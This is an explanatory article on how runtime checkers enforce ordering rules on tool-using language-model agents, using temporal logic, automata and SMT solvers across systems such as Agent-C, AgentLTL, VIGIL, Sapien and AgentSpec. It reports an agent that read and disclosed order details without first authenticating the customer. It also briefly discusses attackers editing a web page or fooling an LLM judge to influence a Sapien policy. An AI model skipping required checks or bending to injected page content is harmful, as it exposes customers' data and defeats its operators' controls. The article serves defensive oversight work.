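# Enforcing temporal safety rules on language models during generation

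## Background: token generation, tool calls and rules about order

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers increasingly connect these models to other software so that they can look up a customer, issue a refund or book a flight. A model connected in this way is called an agent. Many of the rules an agent has to follow concern the order of its actions. For example, an agent working for a bank should check a caller's identity before opening the caller's account. Temporal enforcement during generation is a family of methods for making a model follow such rules. A developer writes the rules in a formal language, and a checking program compares them with what the model has done so far and intervenes while the model is still writing its next action. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents one such system, called Agent-C,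 and *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) presents another, also called MENTOR.

### From tokens to tool calls

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a short unit of text, often part of a word. At each step the model takes in its whole context (the instructions, the conversation and its own output so far) and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. These probabilities make up the next-token distribution. The software around the model draws one token from the distribution, appends it to the context and runs the model again. The probability of a complete output t₁, …, tₙ for an input x is therefore a product of the single steps:

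p(t₁, …, tₙ | x) = p(t₁ | x) · p(t₂ | x, t₁) · … · p(tₙ | x, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Unwanted outputs rarely have a probability of exactly zero under this scheme. An instruction such as "always authenticate first" makes a violation less likely but doesn't rule it out. In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) similarly describe prompt instructions as shaping the distribution over possible courses of action without evaluating the course the model takes. Nonzero probabilities also help enforcement, because when the most probable continuation breaks a rule, others usually remain, and software with access to the distribution can look for one that complies.

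A tool call is a structured request that a model writes for a machine to run a function. It contains the function's name and its arguments. In the format that Kamath and colleagues use, a pair of markers encloses the call, and the text between them is JSON, a common notation for structured data. The name comes before the arguments, so a program monitoring the tokens as they arrive can identify the tool before the model generates the arguments.

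A tool call has no effect outside the model until the agent's runtime, the software that connects the model to its tools, finds the call in the output and passes it to the tool. The tool then runs, and may change a database or charge a card. The runtime adds the result to the model's context as text, and the model continues from there. This repeats until the model produces text with no call in it.

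The trace is the ordered record of these calls, their arguments and their results, and a prefix is the part of the trace produced so far. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) stores the tool name, arguments, result and position in the sequence for each step. Agent-C also stores selected facts read from the tools' own data just before each call, such as which customer owns an order. These facts may not appear in any earlier call or result.

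### A shop assistant that reads too early

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and uses tools to work with a database. In the retail part, the agent handles customer service for an online shop with 500 customers and 1,000 orders. It has 15 tools, seven of which can change the database. A written policy requires the agent, among other things, to authenticate the customer before doing anything else. Authentication here only means finding the customer's record by email address, or by name and postcode.

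In one of the benchmark's tasks, a customer named Sofia Li asks to return a digital camera and gives the order number. Kamath and colleagues ran this task with an agent supervised by DynaGuard, a separate language model that judges whether an agent is following a policy. The agent did not authenticate the customer before it called the tool that reads order details and shared what it found, so anyone with the order number could have obtained the same information.

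Neither of the calls in question is suspicious by itself. Compare two sessions:

1. The assistant looks up the customer by email and finds a record, then reads the order.
2. The assistant reads the order, then looks up the customer by email and finds a record.

Both sessions contain the same two calls with the same arguments and results. A checker that examines each call with no memory of the others must return the same verdicts for both sessions, so it either blocks the proper session or passes the improper one. Ordinary access control has this limitation because the assistant needs permission to use both tools, and a table of permissions cannot specify that one may be used only after the other. Kaptein and colleagues conclude that any policy that depends on the path an agent has taken must be evaluated at run time.

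A developer could instead build the condition into the order tool. τ-bench enforces some of its restrictions this way; for instance, its tools return an error if a payment method is not in the customer's profile. To enforce a rule about the order of events, however, the tool would need a record of what happened earlier in the session, so this approach still requires history-keeping but moves it into the tool.

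Checking only the outcome can also miss a skipped step. Yao and colleagues score a session mainly by comparing the final database with the correct one. Reading a customer's order doesn't change the database, so this comparison can't show whether the agent did it. They acknowledge the gap, giving the example of an agent that processes a return without the customer's explicit confirmation and still earns full marks.

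### Safety properties and obligations

"Authenticate the customer before reading an order" is a safety property. *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1986) informally describes such a property as one under which some "bad thing" does not happen. *Safety and Liveness* (Tripakis, 2019) defines it more precisely as a property for which every violating trace has a bad prefix, meaning a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. In the shop, the bad prefix ends when the assistant reads an order without having authenticated the customer. Authenticating the customer later does not undo the violation. A checker can therefore recognise the violation at the call that causes it and refuse that call.

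Other rules require something to happen. Suppose the shop also wants the assistant to send a written confirmation whenever it registers a return. Between the return and the confirmation, the assistant has an obligation that Anand and colleagues call an "open duty". No call made during that time breaks the rule, because the confirmation could still follow. The rule is broken only if the session ends without one. A checker therefore has no offending call to block, and can only remind the model of what is outstanding or refuse to let it finish.

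Adding a deadline gives the rule a bad prefix. If the confirmation has to follow within three calls, then once the third call has passed without one, no later step can satisfy the rule. Elkoussy and Perez therefore count rules with such a window among those that a checker can enforce during the session, and check open-ended rules only after it ends.

### Writing the rules in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a notation for rules about sequences, first proposed for specifying concurrent programs. It starts from atomic propositions, which are statements that are true or false at each step of a trace. For the shop, let *read* be true at a step where the assistant reads an order, *auth* where a lookup has found the customer, *return* where the assistant registers a return, and *confirm* where it sends the confirmation. LTL formulas combine these statements using temporal operators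 and the usual "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→).

| Operator | Symbol | Meaning | Example from the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | G φ | φ holds now and at every later step | G ¬read: the assistant never reads an order |
| Eventually | F φ | φ holds now or at some later step | F confirm: the assistant sends a confirmation at some point |
| Until | φ U ψ | ψ holds now or later, and φ holds at every step before that | ¬read U auth: the assistant does authenticate the customer, and reads no order before then |
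| Weak until | φ W ψ | as for "until", except that ψ may never come, and then φ must hold throughout | ¬read W auth: the assistant reads no order before authenticating, but need not authenticate |

Until (U) is the basic operator, and the others are defined from it. On a trace with steps 0 to n−1, φ U ψ holds at step i if ψ holds at some step j with i ≤ j < n and φ holds at every step k with i ≤ k < j. F φ abbreviates *true* U φ, G φ abbreviates ¬F ¬φ, and φ W ψ abbreviates (φ U ψ) ∨ G φ.

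The two forms of "until" differ when the second event never happens. If a customer only asks for the shop's opening hours and never authenticates, the session violates ¬read U auth but satisfies ¬read W auth. The stronger formula is equivalent to (¬read W auth) ∧ F auth, so it combines a safety property with an obligation to authenticate eventually. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) gives a standard pattern for putting three events in order, (¬c U b) ∧ (¬b U a), which also requires a and b to occur but leaves c optional. That suits a robot sent on an errand, but weak until is usually the better choice for a shop assistant, whose customers may want only part of the sequence.

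The confirmation rule becomes G(return → F confirm), which means that at every step, if the assistant registers a return, a confirmation comes at that step or later.

The original semantics of LTL assumes traces that never end, which suits an operating system but not a conversation with a customer. On an infinite trace, F confirm can never fail at any particular moment, because confirm could still happen later. LTLf avoids this problem by keeping the same syntax but interpreting formulas over finite traces. *Time to Reason* (2026) cites planning and process mining (the analysis of business event logs) as other fields where finite traces are the more natural model.

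Moving from infinite to finite traces can change what a formula means. *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and Vardi, 2013) examines this effect in several classical formulas. G F φ requires φ to recur forever on an infinite trace, but on a finite trace it requires only that φ hold at the last step, because no step follows it. F G φ, which on infinite traces means that φ becomes permanent from some point on, reduces to the same condition. A developer who wrote G F confirm to require regular confirmations would get a rule about only the final call of the session. The response pattern G(return → F confirm) keeps its intended meaning, and is now definitely true or false when the trace ends. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) uses this in its system ContrAgent, where a rule with an unanswered trigger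 stays active during the session and fails if the session ends without the response.

### Automata and solvers

A finite automaton is a machine with a finite number of states. It reads a sequence one item at a time, changes state according to what it reads, and accepts the sequence if it finishes in an accepting state. Every LTLf formula has an equivalent automaton that accepts exactly the traces satisfying the formula. Three states are enough for ¬read W auth: nobody authenticated yet, customer authenticated, and rule broken. Once the automaton enters the rule-broken state, it stays there.

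An automaton of this kind works with statements that are either true or false, but rules about tool calls often depend on data. If an assistant authenticates Sofia Li and then reads a stranger's order, it has made its calls in the right sequence but still leaked information, so Kamath and colleagues' version of the rule also requires that the customer found by the lookup own the order. Names, order numbers and amounts can take infinitely many values, so an automaton can't have a separate state for each. An SMT solver is a program that decides whether any values can make a logical formula over numbers, strings and other data true, and it can usually supply such values if they exist. If the lookup found one customer and the order belongs to another, the solver finds that no values satisfy "owner equals authenticated customer". Agent-C and MENTOR both use the solver Z3, but MENTOR uses a finite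 graph to check the order of calls and Z3 to check their arguments.

### Where a rule can act

A system can apply a rule to each token as the model generates it, to a finished tool call before it runs, to finished text before delivery, or to the log afterwards.

Enforcing rules on tokens changes what the model can write. MENTOR can set the probability of forbidden tokens to zero (masking), and Agent-C can discard the tokens of a non-compliant call and have the model generate again. In Sofia Li's session, every call to the order tool is forbidden until somebody has authenticated, so masking could exclude the tool before the model finished writing its name. Such enforcement requires access to the next-token distribution, which commercial providers generally do not expose in full. Without that access, Agent-C asks the model for a new answer instead.

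A pre-execution check examines the complete call, with all its arguments, to determine whether it should run. It needs only the call and the trace, so it works with any model. ContrAgent and AgentLTL (Elkoussy and Perez) both work this way during a session. Such a check would have stopped the order tool from running for Sofia Li, but the model would already have used tokens to generate the call and might well generate it again.

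An output filter checks finished text, so it acts even later, after the tool has run. It could stop the assistant's reply, including the details of the order, from reaching the customer. That may be enough to protect the data if the tool only reads it, but it is too late to prevent a refund that the tool has already paid out.

Checking the log after a session can't prevent violations in that session, but the trace is complete, so the check can determine whether even open-ended obligations were met. Developers use such checks to measure how often an agent breaks its rules and, in AgentLTL's case, to train it to break them less. The same formula can be checked during the session or after it. Xiao and colleagues prove that the two checks agree for safety properties if the rule's assumptions about the agent's surroundings hold, meaning that the finished log shows a violation exactly when some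 prefix of it had already shown one.

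## Languages for writing temporal rules

LMQL is an early language for placing formal conditions on a model's output. *Prompting Is Programming* (Beurer-Kellner, Fischer and Vechev, 2022) describes it as a query language that borrows elements from SQL, the standard database language. An LMQL program is a text with named gaps for the model to fill, and its `where` clause sets conditions on what fills each gap. In one example, the model lists things to take on a trip. Each item must come from a given list ("passport", "phone", "keys" and so on) and have no more than two words. In another, the model writes a joke whose question must have fewer than 20 words and whose punchline must have more than ten characters.

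These conditions concern words and characters, but models produce tokens and differ in how they split text into tokens. LMQL converts the conditions into token masks, which limit the model at each step to tokens that could still lead to permitted text. The programmer therefore doesn't need to know how a particular model splits text.

LMQL needs no rules about the order of steps, because the programmer's script already sets that order. The travel program prompts the model for two items in a loop and then for the most important one. An agent with tools chooses its own next step, so a developer who wants a particular order has to state it as a rule. Languages for agents therefore put conditions on the trace of tool calls.

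### The five predicates of Agent-C

Agent-C has its own domain-specific language (DSL), a small formal language made for one job. Kamath and colleagues built it from five predicates, each of which names one or two tools and attaches a condition to each tool. They define the predicates by translating them into first-order logic, which adds "for all" (∀) and "there exists" (∃) to "and", "or" and "not". In the table, T(t) is the tool the agent calls at step t, P and P′ are tools, and the φs are conditions on data such as the calls' arguments.

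| Predicate | Translation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Forall(P, φ) | ∀t: T(t) = P → φ | `Forall(rm(path=p), p != "/root")`: the agent never deletes /root |
| Exists(P, φ) | ∃t: T(t) = P ∧ φ | `Exists(create(resource=r), r == "456")`: the agent creates resource 456 at some point |
| Before(P, φ₁, P′, φ₂) | ∀t: (T(t) = P ∧ φ₁) → ∃t′ < t: T(t′) = P′ ∧ φ₂ | `Before(read(file=f1), True, open(file=f2), f1 == f2)`: the agent opens a file before reading it |
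| After(P, φ₁, P′, φ₂) | ∀t: (T(t) = P ∧ φ₁) → ∃t′ > t: T(t′) = P′ ∧ φ₂ | `After(open(file=f1), True, close(file=f2), f1 == f2)`: the agent closes every file it opens |
| Seq(P, φ₁, P′, φ₂) | ∃t ∃t′ > t: T(t) = P ∧ φ₁ ∧ T(t′) = P′ ∧ φ₂ | `Seq(use(resource=r1), r1 == "123", dispose(resource=r2), r1 == r2)`: the agent uses resource 123 and later disposes of it |

Conditions can compare values, add and multiply numbers, and measure, join or search strings. Developers can combine whole predicates with "and", "or" and "not".

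If the data conditions are trivial, a Before rule for reading orders is equivalent to the shop's weak-until formula, ¬read W auth. Forall and Before express safety properties, while Exists, After and Seq create obligations. Negating Exists or Seq produces a prohibition. For example, ¬Seq(refund, True, refund, True) forbids a refund after an earlier one, so a session can have at most one refund.

Seq is much weaker than Before as a way to write the login rule. Suppose the assistant reads a stranger's order, then authenticates the customer, then reads the customer's own order. This session satisfies Seq, which requires only a login followed by a read. Before applies to every read, so the first read violates it because no login came earlier.

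In Before, φ₁ determines when the rule applies, and φ₂ determines what it then requires. Suppose the shop allows customers to cancel only pending orders. If a developer puts "the order is pending" in φ₁, the rule will apply only to pending orders and won't stop customers from cancelling the rest. In their instructions for drafting rules, Kamath and colleagues therefore recommend leaving φ₁ as `True` and putting every requirement in φ₂.

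Kamath and colleagues describe the Agent-C language as close to first-order LTL, an extension of LTL in which events carry data and formulas can quantify over that data. The language covers only part of this logic and leaves out the "next" operator, which refers to the step immediately after the current one. An Agent-C rule can therefore require a login before a read, but not immediately before it. Kamath and colleagues note that new predicates could add this ability.

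### The authentication rule, line by line

The rule that would have stopped the assistant in Sofia Li's session is a single Before with these parts:

| Part of the rule | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `get_order_details(order_id=order_id), True` | The rule applies whenever the assistant reads an order, whatever the order number. |
| `f:find_user_id_by_email(email=.*)` | An earlier call must have looked up a customer by email. The pattern `.*` matches any address, and `f` is a label for this call. |
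| `output(f) != "Error: user not found"` | The lookup must have found somebody. |
| `state(order_belongs_to(order_id)) == output(f)` | The owner of the order must be the customer that the lookup found. |
| `state(exists_order(order_id)) == true` | The order must exist. |

The expression `output(f)` stands for the text the lookup returned, which is the customer's ID if the lookup succeeded. Without this condition, a failed lookup would count as a login.

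The expression `state(...)` stands for a fact that Agent-C reads from the tools' own data, here the owner of the order. The tools' developers provide small read-only functions for reading these facts, and the retail rules have eleven of them. One returns an order's status, and another checks whether a refund would go to the original payment method. When the model proposes to read the order, the rule compares the lookup result with the owner on record, even if the login took place much earlier.

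The store's policy requires the customer's explicit approval before the assistant changes the database, but customers give approval in conversation rather than through a tool call. Kamath and colleagues added a tool called `action_confirmed`, which serves only to record the approval in the trace. Their rule for cancelling an order requires an earlier `action_confirmed` call with the same order number and the name of the action. This call shows only that the model recorded an approval, so the customer may not have given one.

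The authentication rule covers only the email lookup, although the policy also accepts a name and postcode. The cancellation rule allows either lookup by joining two Before rules, one per lookup tool, with "or". Under the published translation, either every cancellation in the session must follow an email lookup of the order's owner, or every one must follow a name-and-postcode lookup. If the assistant cancels one customer's order after an email lookup and another customer's after a name-and-postcode lookup, each cancellation follows a proper lookup, but neither half of the rule holds for the whole session. The combined rule is therefore slightly stricter than the policy, but only when one session serves two customers.

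### Why rules cannot refer to future results

When the model proposes to read an order, all the information the authentication rule needs is available, because the lookup has already returned its result and Agent-C can query the database. A rule that every customer lookup must succeed would be different, because Agent-C has to allow or block a call before the tool runs, when the result is still unknown. The solver checks whether some continuation could satisfy the rules, so the possibility of a successful lookup could be enough for Agent-C to allow the call. If the tool then returned an error, the trace would break the rule even though Agent-C had allowed the call.

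Kamath and colleagues therefore forbid rules from referring to the output of the current call or any later one. Their proof that Agent-C keeps traces compliant depends on this restriction. Because a rule can use a tool's output only to check later calls, adding that output to the trace can't make a compliant trace non-compliant.

The same applies to `state(...)`, since the database may change before a future call. A Before rule can use it because Agent-C checks each regulated call as it comes up. A negated Before rule requires the agent to make, at some point, a call that lacks the proper predecessor. That call and the data that the condition refers to may both still lie in the future. Seq has the same problem. After a developer has rewritten a specification so that "not" applies only to single predicates, Kamath and colleagues don't allow it to use `output` or `state` inside a Seq or a negated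 Before. However, their printed formula for Seq passes state and output to its second condition, which contradicts this restriction.

The restriction limits which obligations a developer can write. Exists and After can require the agent to call the tool that sends a confirmation, with particular arguments, but they can't require the call to succeed, so a call that ends in an error would still fulfil the obligation.

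### Two traps in combining rules

Suppose the shop wants two things to happen before every refund: the assistant reads the order and then records the customer's approval. A natural attempt is to chain two rules, leaving out the data conditions:

Before(refund, approve) ∧ Before(approve, read)

This guarantees the right sequence before each refund, but it also prevents the assistant from recording any approval until it has read an order. A customer who only wants to change an address on file would have to wait while the assistant opened an order unnecessarily. Kamath and colleagues warn about this extra requirement, although their example lists the tools in the reverse of the order their definition requires.

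The developer can use the condition φ₁ to reduce the damage by limiting the second rule to refund approvals, since `action_confirmed` takes the name of the approved action as an argument. The assistant then has to read an order before recording approval for a refund, even if the refund never happens, but other approvals are unaffected.

Seq rules can fail in the opposite way, by requiring too little. To require three calls P, P′ and P″ in order, Kamath and colleagues combine three rules, one for each pair:

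Seq(P, P′) ∧ Seq(P′, P″) ∧ Seq(P, P″)

This works if the agent calls each tool once, but it is inexact when calls repeat. Let the three tools be read, approve and refund, with no conditions on the data, and consider this session:

1. The assistant records an approval.
2. It reads the order.
3. It issues the refund.
4. It records an approval again.

A read comes before an approval (steps 2 and 4), an approval comes before a refund (steps 1 and 3), and a read comes before a refund (steps 2 and 3). All three rules hold, yet the session never contains a read, then an approval, then a refund. The only approval before the refund came at step 1, when the assistant had not yet looked at the order.

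Each Seq has its own "there exists", so one rule can rely on the approval at step 4 while another relies on the approval at step 1. Data conditions prevent this only if they force every rule to use the same call, for instance by requiring a reference number that only one approval can have. An exact formula would need a single "there exists" covering three steps, t < t′ < t″, but each Agent-C predicate relates at most two calls.

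### AgentLTL

AgentLTL, the language of Elkoussy and Perez, has a predicate for this case called InOrder. It takes a list of tools of any length and holds if the trace contains calls to them in that order, so it would fail on the session with the misplaced approval. Other built-in predicates count the calls to a tool (CalledN), limit the number of steps between two calls (WithinSteps), or require one branch of a procedure and forbid the other (BranchCalled). AgentLTL also has all the LTL operators, including "next".

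Its quantifiers range over finite lists taken from the trace. A rule can require, for example, that the agent pass every number returned by one tool to another tool. If the list is empty, a "for all" rule holds automatically, which can be misleading. Elkoussy and Perez wrote a rule that every name, file path or number in an agent's final answer must appear in some tool output. An agent that declined to answer passed, because its answer contained nothing to check.

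AgentLTL also has a predicate called Before, but it differs from Agent-C's. It lists the earlier tool first, compares only the first call to each tool, and is false if the agent never calls one of them. The login rule therefore needs an exception for sessions in which the assistant reads no orders:

¬Called(get_order_details) ∨ Before(find_user_id_by_email, get_order_details)

This captures the sequence of the calls but not the data. A failed lookup satisfies it, and so does a successful lookup of someone who doesn't own the order. To rule out these cases, a developer can write an "open predicate", a custom true-or-false function that receives the trace, the current position and statistics about the run. AgentLTL has no counterpart to Agent-C's `state(...)`, so the function can determine who owns an order only if the trace already contains that information.

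Developers also need open predicates for tests that depend on the current step. By the definitions in the paper's appendix, the other built-in predicates depend on the whole trace, regardless of the current step. For example, G(Called(search) → F Called(cite)) does not guarantee a citation after every search. If the agent cites first and searches afterwards, both Called predicates are true at every step, so the formula holds. For rules about order, InOrder and Before are safer than putting temporal operators around Called.

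### VIGIL

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VIGIL*, start from the familiar access-control rule, which names an action, a resource and a condition, and apply it to the whole trace. In VIGIL's language, a pattern selects events by their action, arguments, output text, or success or failure. Six temporal forms then constrain when those events may occur:

| Form | Requirement |
|---|---|
| abs(ψ) | No event matches ψ. |
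| prec(ψ, ψ′) | Every ψ has a ψ′ somewhere before it. |
| resp(ψ, ψ′) | Every ψ has a ψ′ somewhere after it. |
| bresp(ψ, ψ′), with a bound ℓ | Every ψ has a ψ′ within the next ℓ events. |
| rslv(ψ, ψ′) | By the end of the run, a ψ′ has settled the most recent ψ. Earlier ones no longer count. |
| until(ψ, ψ′, ψ_b) | After a ψ, the event ψ_b may not occur until a ψ′ has occurred. |

The forms prec and resp correspond to Agent-C's Before and After. The form until relates three events, which no single Agent-C predicate does. A shop could use it to block refunds after a change of address until the customer authenticates again. A Before rule would allow the refund based on the original login, even though that login came before the change.

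With s = ⊤ meaning that a call succeeded, the login rule is:

prec(a ∈ {get_order_details}, a ∈ {find_user_id_by_email} ∧ s = ⊤)

VIGIL can also require two calls to concern the same thing by using the same variable for an argument in each. Li and colleagues illustrate this with software that detects moving objects in dashcam video. The agent estimates how the camera moved and must validate that estimate before another tool uses it. The rule uses one variable for the estimate in both the validation call and the later tool call, so validating a different file does not count.

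The variable can match only arguments, and VIGIL compares outputs with fixed text patterns. VIGIL therefore cannot express the rest of the authentication rule, which compares the customer's ID with the order's owner. The ID is in the lookup's output and the owner is in the shop's database, and VIGIL has no way to refer to either value.

For requirements outside the six forms, developers can write a formula with "always" (□), "at some earlier point" (◇⁻) and "at some later point" (◇⁺). These operators can be nested, which gives an exact version of the refund rule that was difficult to write in Agent-C:

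□(refund → ◇⁻(approve ∧ ◇⁻ read))

Every refund must follow an approval that itself follows a read. Approvals for other purposes are unaffected.

### Sapien

Rules in Agent-C, AgentLTL and VIGIL mostly restrict an agent that is otherwise free to act. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead describes everything the agent may do and denies the rest. A language model writes a new policy for each user request, because whether a payment is proper or theft can depend on the task.

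A Sapien policy is a regular expression, a standard notation for patterns in sequences, applied to tool calls. A dot between calls puts them in order, a plus sign means either one can occur, and a star after a call allows any number of repetitions. Sapien permits a call only if the trace so far, with that call added, is the beginning of some sequence that matches the expression. `@x` stores a call's arguments and result under the name x for use in later conditions, which are ordinary Python functions.

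Suppose the shop's lookup tool returned a list of the customer's order numbers, empty if it found nobody. A policy for a customer who only wants to know about existing orders could then be:

```
(find_customer@tries)+ . read_order(order_id=PREDICATE(is_own))*

def is_own(order_id):
    return any(order_id in t.result for t in tries)
```

The plus sign after the brackets means "one or more times". The assistant may look up a customer as often as necessary and may then read any number of orders, if each order number appeared in a lookup result. It can't read an order first, because no matching sequence begins that way. It can't issue a refund either, because the policy doesn't mention refunds. Listing what is allowed can also block harmless actions. This policy blocks a second lookup after the first read because its author didn't provide for one.

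Sapien has a shuffle operator, `||`, for independent subtasks. The policy `(read_inbox . send_email) || (search_web . post_msg)` keeps each pair in order but lets the agent interleave them. This allows six orderings, and the number grows quickly as tasks get longer, so listing them all as alternatives would soon become impractical.

Some requests don't reveal in advance what the agent will have to do. If a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks on a particular web page, the policy can allow the agent only to fetch that page and leave the later steps unspecified. Once the agent has the page, Sapien has a language model write the missing part of the policy from the page's contents. Anyone who can edit the page can therefore influence the policy. Tiffany and colleagues accept this because the user delegated the choice of tasks to the page, and someone who can edit it could already add a harmful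 task to the list.

Python can't check some conditions, such as whether an email is a fair summary of a document. For these, a policy can include a yes-or-no question for a language model to answer. An attacker might trick that model into answering yes, but the answer can't permit anything that the rest of the expression forbids.

Sapien can't impose obligations, because it accepts any beginning of a permitted sequence and so lets the agent stop at any point. The policy `register_return . send_confirmation` forbids a confirmation before the return, but an agent that registers the return and then stops doesn't violate it.

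### AgentSpec

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed a language with no notation for order at all. An AgentSpec rule names an event that triggers it, conditions to check and a response. Their introductory example pauses a bank transfer and asks the user to confirm it if the recipient is not a verified family member. Triggers can also be events in the agent's surroundings, such as a self-driving car detecting a red light. The login rule could look like this:

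```
rule @login_first
trigger get_order_details
check !customer_authenticated
enforce stop
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". The temporal part of the rule is hidden in `customer_authenticated`, a function the developer must write to search the session history for a suitable lookup. Such a function can test anything a program can compute, including who owns the order. But AgentSpec only runs the function and uses its result. It has no formula to give to a solver, so unlike Agent-C, it can't work out from the rule whether an unfinished session could still comply. Sapien's Python conditions are similarly opaque, but in Sapien the expression still shows the order of the calls.

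AgentSpec rules are more specific about the response, which can be to stop the action, ask the user, have the model re-examine its plan, or carry out a different action. A rule can also trigger when the agent finishes its task, which offers a way to handle obligations. For example, if no confirmation has gone out by then, the rule can send one. In AgentLTL, each rule has a severity level that determines whether a violation logs a warning, blocks the call, or ends the run. Agent-C's rules specify no response because Agent-C handles every violation the same way, by rejecting the call and having the model try again.

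## Checking whether a partial trace can still comply

The rules describe whole sessions, but during a session the checker has only a prefix of the trace. To check a proposed call, it adds the call to the prefix and determines whether at least one continuation would satisfy the specification. If none would, the extended prefix is a bad prefix, and the checker has to reject the call.

*Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (2020) distinguishes four verdicts on a prefix. The verdict depends on whether the trace would comply if the session stopped now and whether further calls could change that.

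| Verdict | If the session stopped now | If it continues | Example from the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently satisfied | It complies | Every continuation complies | F auth, after a successful lookup |
| Temporarily satisfied | It complies | Some continuation violates the rule | ¬read W auth, at the start of the session |
| Temporarily violated | It violates the rule | Some continuation complies | G(return → F confirm), after a return with no confirmation yet |
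| Permanently violated | It violates the rule | No continuation complies | ¬read W auth, after a read with no login |

A call may go ahead unless it leads to a permanent violation. The session may end only when there is no violation, even a temporary one, because no later call can repair it.

A checker that instead allowed a call only if every continuation complied would reject almost everything. Even the empty trace would fail, because the assistant could go on to read an order without authenticating anybody. A successful lookup would not help if the rule also required the customer to own the order, since the assistant could still read another customer's. Kamath and colleagues reject this test as too strict because a violating continuation "is not guaranteed to materialize". Agent-C checks every call, so it can refuse the violating one if the model proposes it.

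### Agent-C: searching for a complete session

Agent-C puts the question to the solver Z3 as a single formula. The symbol τ stands for the whole session, and τ[t] for the event at step t. One part of the formula, ⟦τ₀⟧, fixes the events recorded so far and leaves all later steps open. The other part, ⟦Ψ⟧, is the specification translated into first-order logic. Kamath and colleagues call the prefix τ₀ compliant if this implication is not valid, meaning that it does not hold for every way of filling in the open steps:

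⟦τ₀⟧ → ¬⟦Ψ⟧

If the implication were valid, every session beginning with τ₀ would break the specification.

Solvers test whether a formula is satisfiable, so a short lemma converts the question. A formula is valid exactly when its negation is unsatisfiable, and the negation of "A → ¬B" is "A ∧ B". The prefix is therefore compliant exactly when Z3 can satisfy

⟦τ₀⟧ ∧ ⟦Ψ⟧

A solution to this formula describes a complete session that starts with the recorded events and continues with calls, arguments and results filled in by the solver. The formula doesn't describe how the tools behave, so the solver can fill in any result that helps satisfy it.

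Steps in the formula are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on without limit, but a real session has to end. Agent-C therefore has a special event called End_safe and two axioms about it:

∃t: τ[t] = End_safe

∀t, t′: (t′ > t ∧ τ[t] = End_safe) → τ[t′] = End_safe

The first axiom requires the session to end at some point, and the second prevents any tool call after that. Suppose one rule requires a log entry after every message to the customer, and another requires a message after every log entry. An endless alternation of messages and log entries would satisfy both rules, but the axioms correctly exclude it for sessions that have to end. No session that contains a message or a log entry can then comply.

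When the model tries to finish, Agent-C checks for unmet obligations by placing End_safe directly after the last recorded call and testing the formula again. This leaves no steps open, so the formula is satisfiable only if the trace already fulfils every obligation. If the test fails, Agent-C ends the session with End_error instead and returns no final text.

Successive queries are nearly identical, since the specification stays the same and the trace grows by one event at a time. Z3's incremental mode can therefore reuse what it derived in earlier queries. Running the same test on the empty trace can expose a contradictory specification before any session begins, because Kamath and colleagues prove that if the empty trace is not compliant, no trace is.

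### Compiling rules into an automaton

If the rules use only a fixed set of true-or-false statements, a developer can do the search in advance. *TRIDENT* (Collura, Tit and colleagues, 2025) compiles an LTLf formula into a deterministic finite automaton, which has exactly one next state for each possible input. It then finds the dead states, from which no accepting state is reachable. At run time, the checker follows the prefix through the automaton and rejects any step that leads to a dead state.

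For the shop, take a specification with two parts. The assistant must authenticate the customer before it reads an order or registers a return, and it must send a confirmation after each return:

(¬(read ∨ return) W auth) ∧ G(return → F confirm)

Four states are enough. In *Start*, nobody has authenticated. In *Identified*, the customer has authenticated and the assistant owes no confirmation. In *Owing*, the assistant has registered a return and not yet confirmed it. *Dead* is the state after an order read or a return without authentication. Each row below gives the next state for each kind of event:

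| Current state | Lookup succeeds | Order read | Return registered | Confirmation sent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Identified | Dead | Dead | Start | Temporarily satisfied |
| Identified | Identified | Identified | Owing | Identified | Temporarily satisfied |
| Owing | Owing | Owing | Owing | Identified | Temporarily violated |
| Dead | Dead | Dead | Dead | Dead | Permanently violated |

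All other events, including a failed lookup, leave the state unchanged. The session may end in either accepting state, *Start* or *Identified*. *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)* (2026) describes how to determine the verdicts from the graph alone. For example, a non-accepting state is permanently violated if it has no path to an accepting one, and temporarily violated otherwise. No state here is permanently satisfied, so a checker that required every continuation to comply would reject every call in the session.

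Collura and colleagues also compute how many tokens each state is from the nearest accepting state. In one of their examples, a text must contain the words "cat" and "politician" before it ends. "Cat" takes one token, "politician" takes three and the end marker takes one, so the starting state is at distance 5. Once the text contains "cat", the distance falls to 4. If the text ends before it contains both words, the distance is infinite, so the state is dead. When the output has a maximum length, the distance can also be compared with the number of tokens left. A text at distance 4 with three tokens left can't comply, even though its state is not dead.

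The main drawback is that the automaton can grow exponentially with the length of the formula. If a session involves ten orders and each return needs its own confirmation, the automaton has to distinguish all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of outstanding confirmations. Compilation happens only once, but Collura and colleagues acknowledge that it may limit their method when constraints are very complex. MENTOR reduces the problem by writing a requirement once with a parameter, such as the origin and destination of a trip, and tracking each trip separately.

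Separate tracking gives the right answer only if the rules don't interact. Suppose the shop must confirm every return by email, and must send no more emails to a customer who opts out. A customer returns a camera, then asks to opt out before the assistant has sent the confirmation. After the opt-out, the assistant could still satisfy the first rule by sending the email or the second by not sending it, but no continuation satisfies both. A joint check would therefore hold back the opt-out until the assistant had sent the confirmation. Li and colleagues explain that VIGIL tests each rule separately and judges open obligations only at the end of the run. It would therefore allow the opt-out, block the confirmation and then report that the confirmation was missing.

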